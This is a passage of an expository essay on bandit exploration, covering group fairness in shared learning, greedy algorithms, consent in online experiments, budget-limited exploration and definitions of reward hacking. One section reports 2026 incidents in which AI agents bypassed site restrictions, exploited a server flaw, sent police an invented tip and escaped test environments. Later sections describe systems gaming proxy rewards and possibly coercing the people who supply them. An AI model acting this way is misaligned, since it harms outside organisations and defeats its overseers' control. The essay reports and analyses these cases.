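After this concession, A still bears almost 90% of the cost. The Nash solution divides the benefit of cooperation, and in this example B can do little for A at low cost to itself. An even split would cost B 200, eight times what it would bear alone, so B would do better to leave.

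Baek and Farias's algorithm first uses its current estimates to calculate how many trials each group should take. When a user arrives, it looks for an option that UCB would choose for some group and that the user's own group has tried fewer times than its share requires. The user gets that option if there is one, and otherwise gets the option with the best average. In the long run, this reaches the Nash solution.

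They define the price of fairness as the fraction of the total saving from cooperation that the fair policy gives up. In the example, the saving falls from 25 to 15.6, so the price is 37.5%. With $G$ groups that could each gain equally, the Nash solution keeps at least $(2\sqrt{G}-1)/G$ of the saving, which is 75% for four groups and 19% for 100. The median price was much lower in randomly generated problems, at 7.3% with three groups and 1.5% with 50. But it ranged from 33% to 52% in problems they designed so that one group could use every option and each of the others only two.

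The paper's case study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause severe harm. The study uses records of 5,700 patients whose correct doses doctors had already found by trial and error, and sorts the doses into low, medium and high. The system has to learn each patient's dose level from characteristics such as age, weight and two genes. The table gives each group's regret divided by $\log T$, with patients grouped first by race and then by age. The paper labels the racial groups only by letter.

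| Group | Learning alone | Lowest total regret | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 25.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Race B | 74.8 | 5.6 | 25.4 |
| Race C | 78.6 | 71.1 | 54.0 |
| All races | 179.1 | 78.6 | 79.4 |
| Under 70 | 164.7 | 151.6 | 149.3 |
| 70 and over | 78.0 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| Both ages | 242.8 | 174.8 | 178.7 |

Under the policy with the lowest total regret, group C incurs 90% of the regret. Sharing data reduces its regret by only 7.6, compared with 69.2 for group B. The Nash solution more than triples group C's reduction, to 24.6, and raises total regret by only 1%. Most of the regret removed from group C shifts to group B, whose regret more than quadruples. The Nash solution makes less difference when patients are grouped by age. Baek and Farias suggest this is because the system's data included patients' age but not their race. Patients of different races could have identical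 data, so what the system learned from one applied directly to another, but patients in different age groups never had identical data.

Baek and Farias fitted a linear model to the records, assumed it was correct, and calculated what each policy would do in the long run. No patient received a dose from either policy. The study is good evidence that a realistic mix of patients can produce a very uneven burden, and that an operator can sometimes spread the burden more evenly without increasing the total much. It does not show how many patients in an actual trial would get a wrong dose.

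### The worst-off group and the earliest users

A stricter standard is to make the largest group regret as small as possible. Blanchard and Goyal (2025) developed an algorithm for this, Col-UCB, in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*. In each round, it lists the options that might still be best for some group, then assigns trials so that the least-tested of these gets as many as possible, subject to a cap on each group's expected loss. An option that is clearly worse for one group is therefore tested mostly on other groups. Blanchard and Goyal prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from factors that grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

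In the two-group example, the larger cost is smallest when the two costs are equal, which means 800 trials on A and 200 on B. The possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Trials on A | Trials on B | Cost to A | Cost to B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 1,000 | 63 | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Lowest total regret | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Nash bargaining | 969 | 31 | 96.9 | 12.5 | 109.4 |
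| Smallest maximum regret | 800 | 200 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Even split of trials | 500 | 500 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

Minimising the maximum regret helps A much more than bargaining does, but B's regret is now more than three times what it would be alone. Whether that is fair depends partly on the fact that B's best option is worth twice as much as A's, which regret ignores because it compares each group only with the best it could have had. Someone who cares about how well off people end up might put even more trials on B. Baek and Farias treat unequal access to good options as a separate problem, because it would remain even if the system had nothing left to learn.

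Blanchard and Goyal also examine when sharing exploration helps the worst-off group. Sharing makes no difference if no two groups have an option in common. If all groups have the same options, worst-case regret is divided by roughly the square root of the number of groups, so each of 100 groups would bear about a tenth of the regret it would bear alone. The guarantee is weaker when options overlap only partly. If at least $N$ groups on average share the options in any subset, and $N$ is at least about $\sqrt{T}$, worst-case regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{2/3}/N^{1/3}$. Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 100 when $N$ is 100, which is no better in order of magnitude than learning alone, and $N$ has to reach 800 to halve it.

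Exploration can also be unfair within a group, because early users bear more of it than later ones. Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, treat each round as a separate person, such as a patient in a clinical trial. They replace the average of people's expected rewards $m_1, \dots, m_T$ with a generalised mean,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t^{\,p}\right)^{1/p} .$$

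When $p$ is 1, this mean is the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls it gives more weight to the people who do worst. Suppose the first two of ten patients have an expected benefit of 0.1 and the other eight have 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.42, but the mean with $p = -1$ is 0.28.

Sarkar and colleagues find that under moderately strict standards, with $p$ between −1 and 0, the lowest achievable regret grows with the square root of the number of options, as it does for the ordinary average. Under stricter standards it grows faster, and at $p = -2$ it is proportional to the number of options. Their algorithm first looks for one option that is reliably beneficial, then alternates between that option and risky trials. The guarantee assumes that no option is harmful on average. It also applies to expected rewards before any random draw, so an individual patient can still get the worst treatment.

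### When a majority makes a minority worse off

In Baek and Farias's main model, a group may gain nothing from the presence of others, but it does not lose in the long run. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) shows that a group can lose over a fixed period. It compares a minority's regret when a system serves only the minority with its regret when the system also serves a majority.

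One example is a route planner that sends each driver over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The planner therefore has a choice for only one driver in 400. It uses LinUCB, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule that Li and colleagues tested on Yahoo!'s front page.

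If the planner serves only the minority, most of its data are about the bottom bridge, so it sends the drivers with a choice over the top bridge. When the majority joins, most of the data are about the top bridge, so the planner sends the drivers with a choice over the bottom bridge instead. The majority's presence therefore harms these drivers if the top bridge is better and helps them if the bottom bridge is better.

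Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of drivers. They prove that when the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant if the planner serves the minority alone, but grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ if it serves everyone. When the bottom bridge is better, the two results swap. One policy would be best for everybody, so the harm comes from how the planner explores rather than from a conflict of interest or a model too simple to fit both groups.

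The losses are small. With a million drivers, 2,500 have a choice, and each loses 0.001 by taking the wrong bridge, so the total loss is at most 2.5. With four million drivers, it is at most 5. The result is important because it shows that more data can lead to worse decisions for a group, but it is little evidence of how large such losses are in real services.

No algorithm can avoid the problem in every case. Telling apart two bridges that differ by 0.001 takes on the order of a million observations, and there are only a million drivers, so any planner has a substantial chance of favouring the wrong bridge. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. An algorithm therefore cannot always match the better of LinUCB's results with and without the majority.

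Baek and Farias object that the example depends on a fixed time horizon. The difference between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows, so each value of $T$ is a different problem. If the difference stays fixed while the number of drivers grows, drivers who have no choice supply plenty of data on both bridges. The minority's regret then becomes negligible relative to $\log T$, and the majority's presence can only help the minority.

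The objection is correct about the long run, but a service with a limited number of users may never reach it. Roads close and news articles go out of date, and the learning starts again with each new option. Baek and Farias acknowledge that the majority can harm the minority in early rounds. Their analysis treats this harm as insignificant because it grows more slowly than $\log T$, even though it still matters to the users in those rounds.

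### Learning without deliberate exploration

Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that the current user bears for the benefit of future users, since the current user would prefer the option that looks best now. A greedy rule always picks that option, which removes the burden, and it can still learn if its users are varied enough.

Suppose two treatments benefit a patient by $\beta_1 x$ and $\beta_2 x$, where $x$ is a characteristic equal to +1 for half of patients and −1 for the other half. If $\beta_1$ seems larger, a greedy system gives treatment 1 to patients with $x = +1$ and treatment 2 to the rest. If $\beta_2$ seems larger, it does the reverse. Either way, half of patients get each treatment, so both estimates keep improving even though the system never gives a patient the treatment that looks worse for them.

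Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the general condition covariate diversity. If $X$ is the list of a person's characteristics, there must be a positive number $\lambda_0$ such that, for every vector $u$,

$$\lambda_{\min}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[XX^{\top}\,\mathbf{1}\{X^{\top}u \ge 0\}\big]\Big) \ge \lambda_0 .$$

Here $u$ is the estimated difference between two options, so the first option looks at least as good for people with $X^{\top}u \ge 0$. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, is positive only if these people vary in every direction. Each option must therefore go to a varied set of people, whatever the system's current estimates are. Bastani and colleagues prove that under this condition, with two options and linear rewards, the greedy rule's regret grows as slowly as that of the best exploring algorithms.

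The condition fails easily. If each treatment also has an effect that is the same for every patient, the system may estimate that one treatment is worse for everyone and stop using it. The condition also fails in the two-bridge example, because the planner cannot distinguish between the drivers who can choose.

Raghavan and colleagues show that, with enough random variation in what the system sees, a greedy rule does nearly as well as any other algorithm on the same problem. The harm that a majority can do to a minority also almost disappears, although the guarantees weaken as the variation gets smaller. Bastani and colleagues cite an empirical comparison on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400.

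When the data are not varied enough, the system can make a permanent mistake, as in the two-option example that opened this section. Slivkins and colleagues give an exact condition for problems with a finite set of possible reward patterns. The greedy rule can fail if there is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards in which an inferior option is best and its reward is the same as in reality. A system that has learned the decoy keeps choosing that option, and the results keep matching its predictions.

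Suppose the true success rates are 60% and 40%. If the system knows that the two rates add up to 100%, there is no decoy, because learning that one option works 40% of the time reveals that the other works 60% of the time. Without that knowledge, there is a decoy, because the other option might work only 30% of the time, and a greedy system could settle on the 40% option for good. Slivkins and colleagues prove that whenever a decoy exists, this happens with positive probability, though it may be very small. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes such failures as typical when the options' results give no information about one another, and reports that they can happen even with many initial samples of each option.

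A greedy rule spares the early users who would have received the trials, but it does not always reduce the overall harm. If it settles on the wrong option, everyone who would have done better with the other one is worse off for as long as the system runs.

Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts greedily and uses a statistical test to check whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they are not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. The test also identifies the option that lacks varied data, so the operator can decide whether to try that option on randomly chosen people or drop it.

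## Exploration on the public: cases, limits and consent

A rule such as epsilon-greedy or UCB determines who gets an uncertain option and when. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, call this autonomous experimentation. Engineers write the rule, and the system then experiments on its users without a person designing each test. Bird and colleagues considered the ethical questions urgent because large populations depend on the services involved, such as transport and healthcare. They also thought the controversy over experiments on platforms such as Facebook had left the particular risks of autonomous experiments largely unexamined.

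### How a bandit differs from an A/B test

In an ordinary A/B test, the operator assigns each user at random to one version or another with a fixed probability (*AExGym*, 2024) and chooses the number of users in advance (Huang and Weinstein, *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform*, 2025). A person therefore decides what to test, on how many people and when to stop, and a colleague or an ethics board can read the plan before the test starts.

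A bandit algorithm changes the split of traffic as results arrive. MSN's servers received a new model every five minutes, too often for a reviewer to approve each comparison between stories, though a reviewer could have approved the exploration rate and the pool of stories. MSN's editors chose the pool, so a reader who got a random story still got one that an editor had accepted. Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), the page for the project behind Bird and colleagues' paper, also covers "semi-autonomous" systems, and the MSN feed was arguably one.

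Autonomy can also spare users the weaker option. If one version of a page gets clicks from 5% of visitors and another from 3%, an A/B test that splits 10,000 visitors evenly shows the weaker version to 5,000 and loses 100 clicks. A bandit can move most visitors to the better version long before such a test would end, and Huang and Weinstein list what is lost by waiting among the drawbacks of A/B tests. But a bandit reacts only to the reward it measures. If the version with more clicks upset some readers, the algorithm would still send more people to it, whereas an experimenter who looked at the results might notice and stop the test.

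### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

The best-known dispute about online experiments concerns one that people designed, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014). For a week in January 2012, the researchers altered which friends' posts appeared in the Facebook News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

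One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each time a person opened the feed, every post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. The posts stayed on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

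Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar number of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so removing 10% of positive posts shortened a feed by 4.68%, and the control feeds were shortened by the same amount. Negative words appeared in 22.4% of posts, so the feeds in that group and its control were shortened by 2.24%. Without separate controls, the researchers could not have distinguished the effect of fewer emotional posts from the effect of a shorter feed.

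The researchers then counted emotional words in people's own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about 1 fewer positive word per 1,000 and 0.4 more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000 and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote 3.3% less when they saw fewer positive posts and 0.3% less when they saw fewer negative ones.

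Kramer and colleagues conclude that emotions spread through the network, but the experiment measured vocabulary, and people may match the tone of what they read without feeling any different. They reply that mimicry alone cannot explain why people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words. This is a fair point, though that effect was very small. The averages also do not show whether a few people, such as those already depressed, reacted much more strongly than the rest.

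The paper said that all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy on joining and that this constituted informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three authors were then based, decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the online textbook *Bit by Bit*, says critics objected mainly that there was no consent beyond the terms of service and no meaningful outside ethics review.

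In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (July 2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, defended the decision to publish the study but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. The Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects, treats both as best practice in most cases. The journal requires its authors to follow that policy, but Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to.

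Outsiders could debate this experiment because it had a stated question, a start and end date, and a published result. A feed trained to increase use could learn by itself to show fewer posts with a certain mood, and might do so for years without anyone treating it as a question about emotions.

### What a system loses if it never explores

Both exploring and avoiding exploration have drawbacks, and the benefit of exploring is hard to measure with ordinary A/B tests. If a video platform lets some users explore and finds a good new video, the comparison group soon sees the video as well, so the two groups look alike. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* by dividing the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users might explore 5% of the catalogue while a separate 5% of users get a separate 5% of videos with no deliberate exploration. Keeping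 the two percentages equal matters because 5% of users spread over the whole catalogue would give each new video too few extra views to make a difference.

Su and colleagues at Google ran the experiment on a short-video platform with billions of users. The exploring system reserved some slots for videos that were new or had few positive responses. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it no longer qualified for these slots and had to compete with the other videos. Only the responses it received after that point counted towards the result.

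With exploration, 119% more videos got over 100 positive responses within a week. Over three months, 48% more got over 10,000, 51% more got over a million, and 54% more got over 10 million. The similarity of these three increases suggests that the additional videos were about as good as the existing ones. By these figures, about a third of the videos that passed a million responses in the exploring half would not have done so without exploration. Some might never have been made, since the gap widened partly because creators in that half began producing more videos that found an audience.

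To see whether viewers benefit from a larger catalogue, Su and colleagues hid a random share of the videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell and kept falling over that period. The drop was roughly proportional to the number of successful videos lost. This is good evidence that shrinking the catalogue hurts, but only indirect evidence that enlarging it helps. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off. Satisfaction is also another proxy, because a model trained on surveys predicts it.

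They also tested a bandit method that uses the ranking model's uncertainty to choose which videos to explore. For each video, it draws a random score from a distribution around the predicted one, then ranks the videos by these draws. Suppose the model predicts a 40% chance that a viewer will finish one video, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 35% chance for another, with a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are normal, the second video ranks higher in about 31% of draws. As data accumulate, its standard deviation shrinks and it ranks higher less often, unless its average rises. In a six-week trial, the method raised positive responses to new videos by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on the videos' age, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose.

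These gains can take time to appear. *PIE* (2023), which describes exploration in another large recommender, reports that watch time can fall temporarily because the system gives up safer choices. An operator that judges a system by a week of watch time may therefore remove exploration that would have helped viewers and new creators later.

### A budget for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, show how an operator can explore while limiting its losses. Their example is an imaginary company that wants to try new content on its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. It already has a default page whose performance it knows. The limit is

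$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every } t,$$

where $I_s$ is the option shown at visit $s$, $\mu_{I_s}$ is its expected reward, $\mu_0$ is the expected reward of the default, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company is willing to lose. The left side minus the right side is the budget, and it must never fall below zero.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05 and the default page has a click rate of 10%. Over 1,000 visits the default would earn 100 clicks on average, so the system must earn at least 95, which leaves a budget of 5 clicks it can lose. If it shows the default every time, each visit adds 0.005 clicks to the budget, which reaches 5 after 1,000 visits. Each later visit raises the required total by 0.095 clicks, so an option with a click rate below 9.5% reduces the budget and one above 9.5% adds to it.

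| Click rate of new option | Change in budget per visit | Visits allowed from a budget of 5 | Allowed if every visit has its own 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.095 | 52 | No |
| 8% | −0.015 | 333 | No |
| 9.5% | 0 | No limit | Yes |
| 12% | +0.025 | No limit | Yes |

The limit applies at every moment, so the system cannot explore heavily at first and make up the loss later. With no evidence about a new option, it has to assume a click rate of zero. It must show the default to 19 people before trying the new option on the twentieth.

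Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option that an ordinary UCB rule would pick. It then calculates the budget that would remain if every uncertain option, including this one, were as bad as the data plausibly allow. If that budget is zero or more, the system shows the option. Otherwise it shows the default. As good results come in, the pessimistic estimate rises and the option needs less of the budget.

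A simpler method would show only the default until the budget could cover the worst loss UCB might cause, and then run UCB freely. Its guaranteed regret is about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ times that of plain UCB, or 200 times in the example. Conservative UCB adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to personalised choices, where the baseline is the company's existing policy. It proves that the extra regret from caution does not grow with the number of users, whereas in Wu and colleagues' guarantee it grows over time.

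The limit guarantees protection only for a company or its manager, which is how both papers present it. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 visitors speak a minority language, and the system shows all of them a page they cannot read while everyone else gets the default. The total is 95 clicks, so the system stays within the limit, although the click rate for that group has fallen from 10% to zero. Success elsewhere allows larger losses. If the system finds a page with a 12% click rate and shows it 1,000 times, it adds 25 clicks to the budget, enough for another 263 visits to a page that nobody clicks.

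A stricter version limits every round separately. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require

$$r_t \ge (1-\alpha)\, r_{b_t} \qquad \text{at every round } t,$$

where $r_t$ is the expected reward of the chosen action and $r_{b_t}$ that of the baseline action. Losses on one person can no longer be offset by gains from another. In the example, the system may show only pages with an expected click rate of at least 9.5%, which excludes the unreadable page if the system estimates click rates separately for speakers of that language.

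A system under this rule needs a way to learn about actions not yet shown to be safe. Moradipari and colleagues have it mix the baseline action with a small random change. If the usual dose of a drug is 5 mg, the system might try 4.9 or 5.1 mg and work outwards as it learns. This suits doses and prices, which can be changed by small amounts, but not a choice between news articles. In their model, total regret still grows at nearly the same rate as without the limit.

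The rule sets a minimum for the expected reward, not for each patient's outcome, so Moradipari and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it would prevent harm to any single patient in a clinical trial. Suppose the usual treatment gives every patient a benefit of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a new one must average at least 0.57. A treatment that cures 58% of patients completely and does nothing for the other 42% would pass. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which applies a similar limit to every step of a longer sequence of decisions, is more careful and advises checking for other ways the algorithm could harm people before deploying it.

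### AI agents on other people's websites

None of these limits covers people outside the system, whose losses do not enter the reward. In several incidents in 2026, AI developers were training or testing agents (models that carry out tasks by using software and websites), and the agents affected organisations that had no part in the work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, meaning the model looked for a way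 around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

In one case, a model working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody acted on it. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The police department agreed that its safeguards had limited the effect, but called the delay "unacceptable". Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's assessment of most of the other cases, because it withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request.

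OpenAI had more serious incidents. In July its models escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. In September an agent in training reached another company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

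Both companies responded by cutting internet access. Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations and will restore it only once it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its agents practise on a stored copy of web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. But isolation is difficult to maintain. Business Standard reports that when OpenAI set other agents to look for weaknesses, they found some in almost every service that still gave its models limited internet access.

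Evaluation measures what a model already does, and the model need not learn from it, so it is not exploration in the strict sense. The police tip was an error in a task, and no algorithm had selected it for the information it would provide. The September incident is closer to exploration because it happened during training, when a model tries different actions and learns from the results, but OpenAI's account does not indicate that the agent reached the chatbot in order to learn. The cases still resemble exploration in that the developer learns something about its model while an outsider who never agreed to take part bears the risk.

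### Whether people must consent

In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology), Taylor argues that online platforms and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the protections that medicine developed. Those protections include the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed Nazi medical experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1979, which followed the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Taylor objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for their own safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

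The blogger jefftk, in *Experiments and Consent*, replies that informed consent is the norm in medicine and academic research but neither required nor customary in most other fields. UPS tested delivery routes that avoided left turns, and companies launch products in trial markets. If a company could show a new page to all its users without asking them or measuring the result, it would be odd to require consent for showing it to half of them and measuring the result. This is a good argument against treating every comparison as medical research. But the examples are mostly low-risk, and what is customary for delivery routes does not settle what a lender or a hospital owes the people it experiments on.

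*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) objects to exploration more because of the harm it can do than because of a lack of permission. It argues that when decisions affect people's lives, it can be "repugnant" to harm one person now for the possible benefit of others later, and gives the example of releasing a prisoner whom the system considers likely to commit a violent crime. The paper also notes that researchers have blamed a lack of exploration for unfairness in predictive policing, so a ban on exploration would harm people too.

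Bird and colleagues apply the Belmont Report's three principles to users: respect for their autonomy, as little risk to them as possible, and a fair distribution of that risk. Consent mainly serves autonomy. People who have agreed to exploration can still face unnecessary risk. They can also bear a disproportionate share of the risk, as happens under policies that divide exploration between groups so as to minimise total loss.

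Legal duties are narrower than any of these principles except jefftk's. The Common Rule applies to research that US federal agencies carry out or fund. By itself, it did not cover a private company's experiments on its own users in 2014, and it still does not in 2026. Journals can require more of researchers who want to publish, which gives companies a reason not to publish experiments that might be controversial.

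Informed consent is also harder to obtain for autonomous experiments than for planned ones, because the operator does not know what the system will later try when a user signs up. Asking each time is impractical for a feed like MSN's. An opt-out is more realistic, because the operator can always give people who opt out the option that currently looks best. If a tenth of MSN's readers opted out, the system would have to raise its exploration rate for the others from 33% to about 37% to collect the same number of random trials. It would also learn only from the readers who stayed in. If those who opted out had different tastes, the system would serve them worse, which is another case of the selective feedback problem.

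Opting out also requires some relationship with the operator. The Philadelphia police had no account with Anthropic, and residents of a street that a navigation app tries as a shortcut have no account with the app. Both groups depend on the operator to restrict what the system can do, notice quickly when something goes wrong, and tell them.

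## How optimising a proxy parts from what was wanted

The limits on exploration in the previous section all cap how much reward a system can lose, and that reward is usually measured in clicks. A system can stay within such a limit and still do harm if clicks are a poor measure of what people wanted.

### A feed with ten units of effort

Suppose a feed divides 10 units of effort between quality, $q$, and provocation, $p$. The operator measures engagement, which is $q + 2p$. Nobody measures value to the user, which is $q - p$. With all the effort in quality, engagement and value are both 10. Each unit moved to provocation adds 1 to engagement and takes 2 from value. A system that maximises engagement therefore moves all ten, which gives an engagement of 20 and a value of −10.

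The operator may have had good reason to trust engagement. Suppose that the feed had less effort to spend in earlier months and always put one unit of it into provocation:

| Month | Quality | Provocation | Engagement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 8 |

Engagement and value rise together, with a correlation of 1, but this line holds only while provocation stays at 1. The records contain no evidence about what more provocation would do. An analyst who extended the line to predict a value of 17 at an engagement of 20 would be assuming that provocation doesn't change.

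If quality and provocation vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the correlation between engagement and value is still 0.76. It turns negative only when the standard deviation of provocation is more than about 0.7 times that of quality. A proxy can therefore look reliable in past data simply because nobody had yet tried to increase the part that does harm.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. High scores correlate with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the system towards cases that were rare in the data the proxy was based on. Reward hacking can therefore look like a kind of distributional shift.

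### Two definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could go wrong at all. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total proxy reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected total true reward. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

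Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and lowers the true reward, as when the feed moves from all quality to all provocation.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable with respect to the owner's true reward, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much.

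The safe proxy stops being safe if the robot may act at random. Cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, has an expected proxy score of 0.1 a day, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0, even though the kitchen plan is worth ten times as much. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose among all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score.

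The proof is short when a policy can pick one of two plans at random and then stick to it. Suppose a proxy and a true reward function form an unhackable pair and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both, and mixing these two in different proportions gives a scale. Any other policy has the same proxy reward as some mix and the same true reward as some mix. If those mixes contained, say, 60% and 40% of the best policy respectively, that other policy would have a higher proxy reward than the half-and-half mix but a lower true reward, so the pair would be hackable. The two proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the two functions rank all policies identically.

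The result still holds when only policies that score close to the maximum are considered, but for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, designers must limit either the available policies or the optimisation, or else stop optimising rewards altogether. They also call their definition "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable even if the only mismatch is that some excellent policy gets a low score. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give a low score to solving climate change, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to do that. A hackable proxy may also never be hacked in practice.

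Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving. A reward function $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two have a positive correlation across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy:

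$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

In one traffic simulator, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a reasonable proxy for journey time. But a system trained to maximise average speed learns to block the motorway on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then moves freely, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

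The two definitions can classify the same feed differently. Average value over the four months was 5, so a fall to −10 is reward hacking under both. Suppose the system instead stops at 8 units of quality and 2 of provocation, with a value of 6. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that reward hacking, because users are better off than before, even though a feed of only quality would have given them 10. Skalse and colleagues would still call the proxy hackable, because their definition concerns what optimisation could do.

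*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the later definition as the less strict one. It is also easier to apply to a deployed system, because an operator can compare a new ranking with the old one. But the result depends on that baseline, so if the old ranking was already harmful, a new one can do nearly as much harm without counting as reward hacking.

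### Why objectives fail

Amodei and colleagues list six sources of reward hacking. The easiest to find in deployed systems is a goal that the system can only partly observe. For example, a feed records clicks and replies but not whether the reader was glad to have seen the post. Another source is Goodhart's law. In their example, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach, and it could then pour bleach down the drain. Organisations also exploit proxies without software. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. A feedback loop, as in an ad system that sets popular ads in larger type, is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the objective reinforces itself.

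For the other three sources, the clearest examples come from laboratories and games. Complicated systems contain bugs, and a learning program treats a bug like any other route to reward. A search procedure meant to evolve a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. Abstract rewards cause trouble because a designer often has to train a model to recognise success, and that model makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was meant to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, and the learned reward wrongly counted this as a success.

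The last source is that the reward is computed somewhere in the physical world, so a capable enough system could interfere with it. A program that plays a board game might tamper with the sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues were most concerned about cases where a person supplies the reward, since the system could increase its reward by coercing that person. A feed rewarded for its users' reactions would be a much milder case if it made them easier to provoke.

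### What engagement ranking selects

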